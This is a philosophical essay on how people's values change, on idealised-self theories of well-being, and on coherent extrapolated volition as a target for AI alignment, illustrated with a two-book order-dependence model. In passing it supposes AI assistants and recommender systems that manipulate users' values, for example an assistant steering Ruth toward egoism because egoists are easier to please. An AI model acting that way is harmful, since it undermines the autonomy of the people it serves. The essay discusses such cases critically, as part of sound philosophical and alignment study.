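In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) starts from changes that people bring about in themselves, and first argues that nobody can acquire a value by endorsing it. Suppose a person has three values and asks whether the first is worth having. If she consults all three, she has already assumed the answer. She could ask instead whether someone with only the other two should adopt the first, but she isn't that person, so she can't use the answer to decide what to do. She might conclude that her values would fit together better if she cared about politics, but this is a conclusion about what she ought to value, and she could reach it while still being bored by politics.

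This helps explain why later approval is such weak evidence. When Ruth the egoist asks whether egoism is a good way to live, she is already judging by egoist values. The altruist who says beforehand that egoism would be a terrible way to live is likewise judging by altruist values, so Callard's argument favours neither of them.

Callard then adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out the implications of who she was. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to be something that happened to her. Either way, she hasn't made herself into someone new.

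Callard's answer is *aspiration*, in which a person works towards a value that she grasps only partly. A student who signs up for a music course may sense something in the music that she can't yet hear. Callard calls her reason for taking the course *proleptic*, because she understands part of it now but could understand it fully only by becoming the person she is trying to be. She struggles to stay interested and keeps trying to get it right without knowing exactly what that would involve. Teachers and friends can help, but they can't usually do the work for her. Joining a gym to become healthier is different, because she already understands the value of health.

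For Callard, the later self sets the standard. We judge the student's early efforts, and the desires and ideas behind them, by whether they bring her closer to the music lover she is trying to become. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because her present desires and ideas can explain what she does.

Two people could therefore read the same novel and change in different ways. Ruth picked it up at an airport and had no wish to live differently. Another altruist, Hannah, had suspected for years that she was neglecting something by never doing anything for herself. She read the novel slowly, tried out its ideas, and rejected some of them. If she ended up an egoist, she brought about much of that change herself.

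Yet Hannah may have been aspiring to something other than egoism, perhaps a way to care about herself as well as other people, and the novel took her much further. Now that she is an egoist, she will probably say that egoism was what she had been looking for all along. Callard expects an aspirant's understanding of her goal to improve on the way, so a change in how Hannah describes it isn't a sign that anything went wrong. But if the novel also changed her idea of the goal, we are again judging its influence by a standard set by the self it produced. What Hannah said and did before she read the novel is better evidence of what she aspired to, although it will necessarily be vague.

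### Being able to turn back

Ammann uses Callard's concept of aspiration as one example of a real change in values, and distinguishes between legitimate and illegitimate changes. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures, so an election can be fair whoever wins. For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change depends on how far the person directs it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

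Her examples all end in a love of jazz, so the value can't explain why we react to them differently. Daniel dozes off at a concert but suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but they didn't set out to change, and the company that designed the system was mainly pursuing profit.

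This account handles the novel better than the earlier ones because it allows different verdicts for different readers. A reader who knows the book's effect and opens it anyway largely directs her own change. Ruth, who knew nothing about the effect, is more like Finley. If her assistant recommended the book because egoists are easier to please, her case is somewhat closer to Elsa's, even though she could have closed the book at any time.

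The freedom to stop may protect Ruth less than it seems to. She can stop reading at page 300 as easily as at page 10, but by page 300 she no longer wants to. A gradual change can take away a person's wish to turn back while leaving her able to do so. That ability therefore protects her only if she can tell early on where the change is leading.

Requiring every change to be reversible halfway may also be too strict. One critic compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. A person might want such a change beforehand, approve of it afterwards, and have good reason to give up the option of stopping in the middle. Ammann takes this objection seriously and accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. It would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world opposed to war. She prefers this to giving up on legitimacy, which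 she thinks risks much worse outcomes. She presents her account as provisional and plans to test it against cases from parenting and education, where people shape children's values long before the children can direct much themselves.

Preventing every change in people's values isn't safe either. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* warns that AI systems can cause illegitimate changes in people's values or hinder legitimate ones. Ammann explains the second danger with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value collapse*. People's values direct their attention, so someone who cares about her health notices food and exercise. When people replace a rich value with a metric, they pay more attention to what the metric covers and less to everything else. A university that judges its students by their grades may stop noticing their curiosity or wisdom, and so lose the chance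 to discover that grades leave something out.

An AI system that optimises the metric can make this worse. A recruiter may see an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. A system that scores applications against the firm's existing criteria will pass over that candidate more consistently than the recruiter would, and the firm may never find out that its criteria were wrong. An assistant that suggests hobbies by matching them to a man's known tastes makes him less likely to come to love something new.

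Ruth may have been in this position before she read the novel. Suppose she had judged how well she was living by a running total of the money she gave away, and over the years had stopped noticing that she was exhausted and never saw her sister. An assistant that maximised her total would keep the novel away from her, along with any other book, friend or holiday that might make her question whether the total was a good measure of her life. She would probably approve of that as well, because she would never find out what she was missing.

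Asking what Ruth would think if she knew everything relevant may not settle the matter. Knowing everything relevant might include having read the novel, and then her better-informed self could approve of egoism for the same reason that the actual Ruth does.

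## Would full information and reflection lead a person to one set of values?

Ruth's case is awkward for *full-information* theories, a popular family that defines what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) traces them to John Stuart Mill, who held, roughly, that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, that option is better for her.

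Such a theory would let an outside agent act on what Alice would want if she understood her choices perfectly, rather than on her latest order. But it gives the agent a single set of values to optimise only if every acceptable way of informing Alice and letting her reflect would lead her to the same values.

### Four ideas of an improved person

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by confronting her with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, without praising or blaming her. He called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. For example, a man who wants to be a surgeon mainly to impress his father might stop wanting it once he fully understood that his father doesn't care what he does for a living. Brandt required only the facts available at the time. Loeb objected in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that this makes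 a person's good depend too much on the science of her day.

In 1986, Peter Railton defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of her, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want her actual self to want or pursue. He specified her actual self because the informed version may want something different for herself. A fully informed Alice would have no use for a nutrition course, but she might well want the actual Alice to take one.

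Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it. In his view, conditions are ideal for valuing something when people imagine it as fully and accurately as they can, which doesn't require knowing every fact about it.

Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* added the requirement that the person's desires be coherent. His fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires as unified as she can. Like Railton, Smith asks what this person would want her actual self to do. His example is Watson's squash player, who would walk over and shake his opponent's hand if he were fully rational. But the actual player might hit his opponent if he got close, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court.

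Smith also made the much bolder claim that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational agents, whatever they wanted to begin with, would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. He expected that they would.

| Philosopher | Improvement | Attitude that counts | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | vivid exposure to available facts | the person's surviving desires | nobody else |
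| Railton | full knowledge, no errors of reasoning | what the informed self wants for the actual self | nobody else |
| Lewis | full imaginative acquaintance | what people like us would want to want | people like us |
| Smith | knowledge, sound reasoning and coherence | what the rational self wants the actual self to do | every rational agent |

An outside agent that serves only Alice needs less agreement than Smith does. It needs only the idealised versions of Alice to agree with one another. They would agree if all rational agents converged, but they could also agree while disagreeing with everyone else.

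### Why idealise at all?

Idealisation appeals especially to people who think that nothing is valuable independently of what anyone wants. They need a way to say that a person can be wrong about her own good. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. A full-information theorist can say that the marriage would be bad for her, because she wouldn't want it if she knew what it would be like. This standard still comes from her own wants, which explains why she should care about it. Loeb finds this link between a person's good and her motives undeniably attractive.

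Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies these theorists in preferring informed wants to actual ones. He compares wants to a watch, whose battery we replace because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and we would have no reason to replace the battery. Likewise, if things are good for a person because she wants them, it's unclear why this should be any less true of what she wants when tired and misinformed.

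Enoch considers several answers. One is that idealisation gives more plausible verdicts, but so would many other theories adjusted to fit the same verdicts. Another is that people already try to picture their options clearly before they choose, but Enoch thinks they do this because they assume there is something to get right. He allows that a theorist could openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that several theorists do.

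Sobel's own answer is that an informed want is a want for the thing itself, whereas the woman wants a happy marriage to a man who exists only in her imagination. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would have them rinse their mouth between flavours and change the order in which they tasted them. We could do this without knowing which flavour they ought to prefer, because we would be trying to give them an accurate impression of each one. Sobel thinks full information likewise gives a person an accurate impression of each life they could lead.

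This is a good answer where the problem is ignorance. It doesn't justify the other improvements that theorists often add, such as calm, empathy or coherence. A woman with a perfect forecast of two careers may still be torn between them, and she can't learn from the forecast whether to decide in a calm mood or an excited one. Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles can be. Enoch was not persuaded either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

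The ice-cream test also depends on the taster's being able to rinse her mouth. It is much harder to rinse out a life.

### Could anyone know every life she might lead?

Sobel himself had attacked full-information theories fifteen years before he defended them against Enoch. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994), he called the approach unworkable. The writer known as Gwern sets out the logic step by step in the online outline *Against utilitarianism*. In simplified form, the argument runs:

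1. The informed self has to rank the lives open to the person correctly.
2. To do so, she has to know what each life would be like for that person.
3. She can't learn all of this from descriptions, so she has to live the lives herself.
4. If she lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like.
5. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she no longer has one point of view from which to compare them.

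Step 3 is close to what Paul says about parenthood, and it is open to dispute. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 thesis that someone could assess a life accurately from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. That seems right for some comparisons. One reader of Gwern's outline points out that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by baboons, and that nobody has to try both to know this. Tupa's argument seems less convincing for a choice between a convent and a large family, where much of what matters is how each life would come to feel.

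For step 4, Sobel uses the example of a first kiss. Someone who has lived through a thousand lives can't find out what it would be like to be kissed for the first time, because by then she has been kissed too often. Changing the order of the lives doesn't help, since only one life's first kiss can come before all the others.

The obvious fix is to have her forget each life before she lives the next, then give her all her memories back at the end. That way, her first kiss in each life still feels like a first kiss. But her opinion of the lives will depend on when we ask for it. As a nun she might rank contemplation highest, and as a mother of five she might think the nun had missed everything important. Even when she has all her memories back, she will have a particular character, and it will affect which of them impress her.

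Gwern lists three possible replies for a defender of amnesia. A rule could combine the verdicts from the different lives, but someone would have to choose the rule, just as someone had to choose the weights for Pettigrew's successive selves. The verdicts might all agree, but that assumes the convergence in question. Or the informed self could stop ranking lives, but then she could not serve as a standard.

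Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar objection to the comparing self, whom she calls the Ideal Advisor. Norlin (1995) explains it by comparing a life of sympathetic attention to other people with one of resolute obtuseness. A person normally has to be sympathetic to appreciate the first and obtuse to appreciate the second. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, and that a theorist could require less, such as that the advisor know everything the person is capable of knowing. This weaker requirement is sensible, but what a person is capable of appreciating depends partly on what she has already experienced.

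Rosati also asks why anyone should listen to the advisor. The advisor needs empathy to know how it feels to have a friend list your faults. If the actual person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may leave her as unmoved as someone who hates chocolate would be to learn that an imaginary version of herself loves it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals among her motives. On this account, a tactless woman already has a reason to listen if she wishes she were kinder, but not if she is happy to be tactless.

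Some human values may also depend on the limits that idealisation removes, as Sobel suggests in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes. Parents treasure their daughter's first steps partly because they will see them only once. An idealised advisor who had raised ten thousand children might find it hard to understand why those steps matter so much to them.

Gwern thinks the argument fails at step 1, because no moral theory could meet a demand for perfect accuracy. If the informed self is allowed to make mistakes, she can also forget things, skip some lives and compare the rest roughly, and still be a useful adviser. But this reply assumes that there is a correct ranking and that her errors are small departures from it. There may be no correct ranking if what she ends up valuing depends on the order in which she learns things.

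### Two books in two orders

Suppose a reader judges ways of life by how they feel and by whether they fit her principles, and gives feeling a weight of 0.5. Book P argues for feeling, and raises the weight on feeling to 0.9 for any reader whose weight is at least 0.4. Book Q argues for principle, and lowers the weight on feeling to 0.1 for any reader whose weight is at most 0.6. A reader who isn't persuaded by a book still understands and remembers it.

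| Order | Start | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q, then P | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If she reads P first, she moves to 0.9, where Q can no longer persuade her. If she reads Q first, she moves to 0.1, where P can no longer persuade her. Either way, she ends up knowing the contents of both books. Rereading them doesn't change her position, because at 0.9 she agrees with P and rejects Q again, and at 0.1 she does the reverse. Both positions are reflective equilibria and attractors.

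A reader who starts below 0.4 finishes at 0.1 whichever book she opens first, and one who starts above 0.6 finishes at 0.9. Order matters only for readers who start in between, who could finish at either value. They are also the readers who would most like to know what they would think after reading everything.

This happens only if each book moves the reader past the point where the other could change her mind. If P raised her weight only to 0.55, she would still be open to Q and would finish at 0.1 in both orders. So even if people change their minds in response to what they read, the order may not matter in the long run.

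She could try to avoid the problem by reading both books before letting either affect her. Both would persuade her, in opposite directions, and she might settle on 0.5. But 0.5 isn't stable, because rereading either book would move her to one end. Alternatively, a theorist could say that an ideal reader's conclusions wouldn't depend on the order of her reading. That would rule out both 0.9 and 0.1 without providing another answer.

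The example proves only that full information and stability don't guarantee a single answer. No experiment could show whether real people are like this reader, since nobody has given a person full information. The closest evidence is about small things, such as the lasting effect of the first price in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiments, and those sessions were short.

### What could make one order the right one?

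A defender of idealisation might answer that one of the orders, or some better procedure, is the right one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that nothing seems able to determine which one is. He considered facts about the world, the person's actual attitudes, and the attitudes she would have once idealised.

A person who knew all the facts would no longer make mistakes such as buying treats for a puppy that is really a robot with no feelings. But the two readers have the same facts, and those facts don't determine how far a person should trust a simple principle over her gut reaction to a case. Scientists favour simple theories because simplicity is often a guide to the truth in their field. It isn't clear why the same rule should apply for someone who believes there are no independent truths about value.

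Carlsmith also doubts that a fully informed person would be recognisable. Holding that much information might take a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself asking for a universe full of tiny mirrored machines, which it can compare only to happiness or abstract jazz, while he would rather have puppies playing on the grass. It may understand something precious that he can't, or it may have turned into somebody else. Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog would ask what the dog would want if it had a brain that large. Human values are too tangled up with beliefs and habits for us to enlarge a person's mind and check that her values were still the same, as we could if they sat in one place, like a goal written into a program.

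Perhaps the person should choose the procedure herself. Coherent extrapolated volition partly takes this approach, since it appeals to the people we wish we were. But someone torn between feeling and principle may be just as torn about how to decide between them, and her choice might depend on something as irrelevant as the weather. Even if she had a clear view, it's unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule everything else she cares about. Watson raised a similar question about Frankfurt's second-order desires. She might also reasonably abandon her favourite procedure if she learnt that it would make her stop loving her brother.

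That leaves the procedure she would choose if she were idealised, but we would first need to decide how to idealise her for that choice, which is circular. One way to break the circle is to look for a procedure that is *self-ratifying*, meaning that the person who comes out of it approves of having gone through it. Unfortunately, this condition is too easy to meet. The reader at 0.9 will say that P was the right book to start with because it kept her from being taken in by Q, and the reader at 0.1 will say that starting with Q protected her from P. Thorough brainwashing could also meet the condition, if its victims came to approve of it.

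Self-ratification rules out some procedures. If someone used lies to make a man value honesty above everything, the man might well object to the method. But self-ratification leaves far too many candidates, and it is the same test of later approval, except that the person gets more information first.

Adding more checks on the reasoning doesn't help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and another ten spending a thousand years checking each step of their reasoning. He would still wonder why there weren't a hundred copies, or why nobody was checking the second ten.

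### Might the differences disappear in the end?

This would matter much less if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. Smith saw some hope of that, because moral argument has sometimes brought people who strongly disagreed to agree, for example about slavery. But people who agree often also share a culture and a history, which may help explain their agreement. The bidders in Ariely and colleagues' study also converged within their groups, but on prices influenced by an irrelevant number.

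Readers of the two books could converge if there were a third book, R, which persuades anyone whose weight on feeling is below 0.7 and raises it to 0.7. R takes the reader stuck at 0.1 to 0.7, where P can persuade her, and P takes her to 0.9. The reader already at 0.9 stays there. If both keep rereading until nothing changes, they end at 0.9 regardless of the order in which they read the books.

A fourth book, S, persuades anyone whose weight is above 0.3 to lower it to 0.3. Since R moves every reader below 0.7 and S moves every reader above 0.3, no weight is stable once S is added, and the reader never settles. More information can therefore reduce the number of stable weights from two to one, and then to none. Which of these would happen to a real person is an empirical question. Carlsmith guesses that where people end up is fairly sensitive to where they start.

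### Living with more than one answer

A person's idealised selves could disagree about a lot and still agree on something useful. For example, a reader could score three jobs out of ten for feeling and for principle, then work out each job's total at both ends of the range of weightings.

| Job | Feeling | Principle | Total at 0.9 | Total at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| village teacher | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
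| war-zone doctor | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| debt collector | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Debt collecting ranks last at every weight in the range, so she would be making a mistake if she took that job, even though nothing in the example makes either of the other two the right one. Carlsmith makes this point with sillier options, doubting that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Partial agreement preserves much of what people wanted from idealisation, because it allows a person to be wrong about her own values. But it doesn't help with the choice between the school and the war zone.

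Another reply is that a good theory should leave some cases open. A commenter on Gwern's outline compares a person's good to baldness. Some men are bald and some aren't, but a definition that drew the line at an exact number of hairs would be worse than a vague one. So if some informed selves prefer one life and others prefer another, we should say that neither life is better. This works when the two lives are close. But people hesitate over borderline cases of baldness, while the readers at 0.9 and 0.1 are each certain of their own view and think the other has gone badly wrong.

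The philosopher Sharon Street would not expect full information and reflection to lead everyone to the same values. In her view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values and the facts, so people who start from different values may have different reasons without anyone being mistaken. In 2009 she defended the possibility of a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. She accepts that he would have reason to do so, though the rest of us would have excellent reason to stop him.

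Many people find this view hard to accept, but it is consistent, and it refutes the idea that values must be universal to be worth having. It fits Caligula better than it fits the reader, because he has a definite outlook from which conclusions can follow. When the reader is at 0.5, neither 0.9 nor 0.1 follows from what she values, because each book would add something new. Street could say that the reader's reasons are those of someone at 0.5. Full information could then correct the reader's mistakes about the jobs, but it couldn't reveal that she had been at 0.9 all along.

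### Deciding what to value

Carlsmith concludes that a person can't discover all her values by asking what some better version of herself would think, and has to decide some of them. A friend of his was upset that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On this view, idealised selves are advisers whom a person doesn't have to obey. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares the usual way of doing ethics without objective values to making a map when there is no territory, and suggests that ethics is better understood as a very general way of deciding what to do.

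Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on ethics without objective moral truths, takes a similar view and says more about when to decide. He compares a person who wants to do good with one who wants to be as fit as possible. The person seeking fitness learns that marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies, and that the idea of fitness doesn't determine which she should train for. She can take up sprinting without thinking that marathon runners have misunderstood fitness. She can also leave the matter open, and Gloor sees nothing wrong with that if she knows what she is doing.

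Gloor thinks that how much a person should leave to future reflection depends on how much she has already made up her mind. Someone with no firm views has almost nothing to lose by reading everything first, while someone who has devoted her life to a cause might abandon it because of what she happened to read. But people who commit themselves early may never hear of a better option, and Gloor points out that moral opinion has changed a great deal over the centuries, mostly for the better. He also warns against waiting for reflection to settle every question, because a person with unlimited time and perfect information might still face one judgement call after another, with no answer that stood out as correct.

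Carlsmith admits that he has no complete answer to how such a decision differs from tossing a coin, but he notes that someone choosing what to live for isn't indifferent between the options, as she would be between two identical tins of soup. Unlike someone tossing a coin, the reader at 0.5 can think about the two people she might become, talk to others who have read the books, and choose the order herself, if she can learn where each order leads before she opens either book. Her choice won't be free of influence, and she might choose differently on another day. But she will have helped determine the result, which she wouldn't have done if P had happened to be on the nearer shelf, or if a librarian who preferred readers at 0.9 had given it to her first.

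## What do several stable endpoints mean for coherent extrapolated volition?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on the result. A reader choosing between two books can think about who she might become before she opens either. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would hand much of that thinking to the AI, for everyone at once.

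Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. It's in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B.

The AI would treat much harder questions in the same way. It would imagine people who knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they wished to be. They would also have "grown up farther together", so that their views developed through contact with other people.

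Yudkowsky gives an example in which a person's wish to be better matters. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but he really just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

CEV is only a starting procedure, meant mainly to work out what kind of AI, if any, people would want to run next. It could then replace itself. Yudkowsky hoped this would let humanity correct the programmers' mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, says CEV is much too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI. It suggests CEV as a goal for a second one, after a simpler AI has dealt with the most urgent dangers.

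### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, for how an extrapolation can become unreliable.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | how unpredictable the person's volition is | a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | how far it contradicts itself | rejecting a banana if you get one, and complaining if you don't |
| Distance | how hard it would be to explain to the present person | anything from a wish she would readily accept to one she would find incomprehensible |

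The reader who gives feeling a weight of 0.5 has a lot of spread, because she could finish at 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which book she reads first. There need not be any muddle at either endpoint, since each position is consistent. There may also be little distance, because she could follow either book's argument today. So an extrapolation can be consistent and easy to understand and still have two answers.

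Including people's wish to improve can reduce or increase spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about a vast number of later decisions that depend on it.

Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

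He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky gives less weight to his rules about how much agreement an action needs. He worries that a procedure that starts by requiring compromise could never drop the requirement, because people would have to compromise on dropping it. He leaves open how much agreement would be enough.

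### One person or many people

The word "coherent" mostly concerns combining different people's volitions. But one person can have several endpoints even before her volition is combined with anyone else's.

A man might value the feeling of heat in his mouth without realising that hot soup and chilli peppers produce it in different ways. Once he learns this, he could decide that he values warmth, spiciness, both or neither. Some defenders of CEV say that the AI should ask his idealised self to decide. That works only if his idealised self would give the same answer however the AI explained the discovery, including whether it mentioned soup or chilli first.

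Combining people can hide this problem or make it worse. Suppose 10,000 readers all start at 0.5, and each tosses a coin to choose which book to read first. The AI can't predict where any one of them will finish, but it can be almost certain that between 48% and 52% of them will finish at 0.9.

Now suppose the readers talk to one another and all start with whichever book the first of them happens to pick up. They will all finish in the same place, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If the AI simulates this once, it will find complete agreement and may not notice that a second simulation could produce the same agreement on the opposite view. Growing up together might therefore give people the same values while making those values harder to predict.

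Yudkowsky's definition of coherence allows for several stable endpoints, because he counts agreement only if the individual volitions have little spread. But to apply it, the AI would have to repeat the simulation many times with small changes, such as a different book on top of the pile.

Two people who disagree can divide a sum of money or take turns. A conflict between two possible endpoints for one person's values needs a different remedy, because she has only one life and neither of the people she might become exists yet to bargain with the other.

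### The 2008 objection

In 2008, Yudkowsky returned to these ideas in a series of online essays about morality. In the discussion, Marcello Herreshoff objected that there was no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent. Which moral arguments a person came to trust might depend on the order in which she heard them and her mood at the time, so a headache on the first day might lead her to a different final morality.

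The computer scientist Wei Dai had a related doubt about whether people's drives would settle into one consistent set of values, since evolution gave people an untidy collection of drives instead of a single goal.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed extrapolation would produce a single outcome. By "coherent" he meant that the AI should act only on the parts that agree. If there were several attractors, it should "hold satisficing avenues open" and not choose between them itself. A *satisficing* outcome is good enough, even if something better is possible.

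This corrects a common misreading of CEV but leaves open how much the AI would have left to act on. Yudkowsky later said he knew about order dependence when he wrote the 2004 essay. Wei Dai checked the essay and agreed that it briefly mentions order dependence, then asked what people should do if the AI reported no coherence at all. If the answer is "nothing", the theory has failed as a guide to what is right.

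Someone else in these discussions argued that "nothing" can't be the right answer, because even a person's present, unimproved preferences are a better guide. Another participant replied that people can still act on their present preferences if the AI shuts down. I think this is a good defence of shutting down when people can manage without the AI, but a weaker one if they built it to deal with a danger they couldn't handle themselves.

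According to Arbital, people's extrapolated volitions are more likely to disagree on some questions than on all of them. Nearly everyone would presumably still want not to be killed if they knew more, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from being killed and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If a procedure found no agreement even about being killed, its designers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly.

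The same account describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, or work out which pizza the person would enjoy most. The helper could also let the person choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned, or predict what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If this prediction depended heavily on how someone explained the circularity, the helper could fall back on one of the other methods.

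That is a sensible way to order a pizza, because all the toppings are acceptable and the person is hungry. A harmless fallback would be much harder to find for a woman who might come to value either motherhood or a solitary religious life, since leaving her alone for twenty years would also help decide between them.

In a 2024 discussion, one critic said there was no good reason to expect any substantial area of coherence. A defender of CEV invited the critic to send him all the money in his bank account, since he apparently had no coherent preference for keeping it. The critic answered that he obviously had preferences now but might not keep them after idealisation.

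The defender also thought that extrapolation would have to produce something at least as coherent as the person is today. This doesn't follow, because the two books replace the reader's one definite weight with two possible ones. The joke about the bank account makes a better point, because neither person she might become is likely to want a stranger to take her savings.

### Would a random endpoint be good enough?

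A participant known as orthonormal accepted that CEV might be chaotic and defended it anyway. He imagined a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, living together comfortably for as long as they liked and discussing what an AI should do with the universe. The AI would carry out a plan once a large majority supported it.

Slightly different versions of this arrangement might settle at different stable endpoints, but orthonormal said he would be fairly happy with an honest random draw from all such procedures. Several answers can be acceptable even if not every answer is, and none of these procedures seems likely to turn the universe into paperclips.

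Yudkowsky is similarly relaxed about the procedure itself. Different reasonable definitions of volition might improve themselves into different final definitions, each best by its own standard. He accepts this ("okay. Whatever"), provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. He adds that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might also change humanity's future.

This argument depends on how bad the worst endpoint is and how good most of them are. Suppose that, by the person's present values, a future with no AI is worth 0 and a hundred equally likely endpoints all lead to futures worth 10. A random draw is then worth 10. If one of them leads to a future worth −1,000 instead, the average falls to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1. The person would be better off with no AI, even though 99 of the 100 endpoints are good.

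A random draw is more dangerous when it is between people. In a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, representatives of different moral views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random one becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with this, which Yudkowsky describes in a 2023 addition to the Arbital account. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If the best future is worth 1 and this hell is worth −100, the expected value of a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01.

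That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would do better to give the cruel 1% every resource they wanted in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

Orthonormal avoids this by drawing only from procedures he already trusts. An agent could do the same for one person by excluding any endpoint that appals her now, such as the Voldemort-like self that worried Carlsmith's friend. But because this test relies on her present values, it might exclude a real improvement that she finds shocking. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would have found much about America in 2000 horrifying, including some of what we would call moral progress.

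### A series of acceptable steps

Stuart Armstrong illustrated another danger with an imaginary series of versions of himself. The earliest wants to be more altruistic. A later version decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. The line between sentient and non-sentient life seems blurred, so the next versions extend their concern to all living things, and eventually to objects. The seventh Armstrong dislikes the destruction of anything, but the original would be appalled at giving up human interests for the sake of rocks.

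Several readers found mistakes in the series. In particular, a blurred line between sentient and non-sentient creatures doesn't imply that they all matter equally. That is a good objection to this example, but an AI would need a general rule for detecting such mistakes. One reader imagined showing the series to an AI as a warning. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one. Its owner isn't clever enough to say, so he asks the AI to make him a little cleverer, and the AI asks him for a rule for deciding which upgrades are safe.

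Armstrong's other argument is that reflection could end very far from where a person began. It usually ends when she no longer wants to change her values, which depends only on the values she has at that point. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step preserves 99% of her remaining resemblance to the person she was at the start. Few people would object to any single step, but only 37% of the resemblance is left after 100 steps, and less than 1% after 500.

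People's values might have no stable endpoint at all. According to a comment on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, values may be adaptations to our surroundings, including our society, and these keep changing. An AI that waited for people's values to settle might then wait forever.

One remedy is to let the starting person reject the result, but a committed racist could then veto any version of himself that had stopped being racist, however good his reasons for changing. Another is to allow only two or three steps before checking with the actual person. That would prevent the slide towards rocks, but nobody has a principled way of choosing the number of steps.

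Christiano has argued for small steps in which each version of a person approves the next. This is attractive because she only has to judge someone very like herself. She may not know whether to trust a version of herself who has thought for a million years, but she can probably tell whether another month of study with good teachers would be a mistake.

Small steps improve the quality of each approval, but the steps in Armstrong's series are also small and approved. To guard against such a series, later versions of the person would also have to explain themselves to earlier ones. Yudkowsky's idea of distance helps because it measures how hard the result would be to explain to the person today, not just to the version just before it. An AI could go ahead without much explanation when the distance is short, and become more hesitant as it grows.

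Alex Flint doubts that an AI could learn enough by extrapolating a model of a person. The model would be based on what she has been like so far, so it might predict her choice of dinner well but still be unreliable about what she would think after centuries of reflection. Real people also learn from a world that surprises them. A couple may discover what they want from a café only after they open one and find that they love the early mornings and can't stand the customers. A simulated couple can learn this only if the simulation already models both the customers and the couple accurately.

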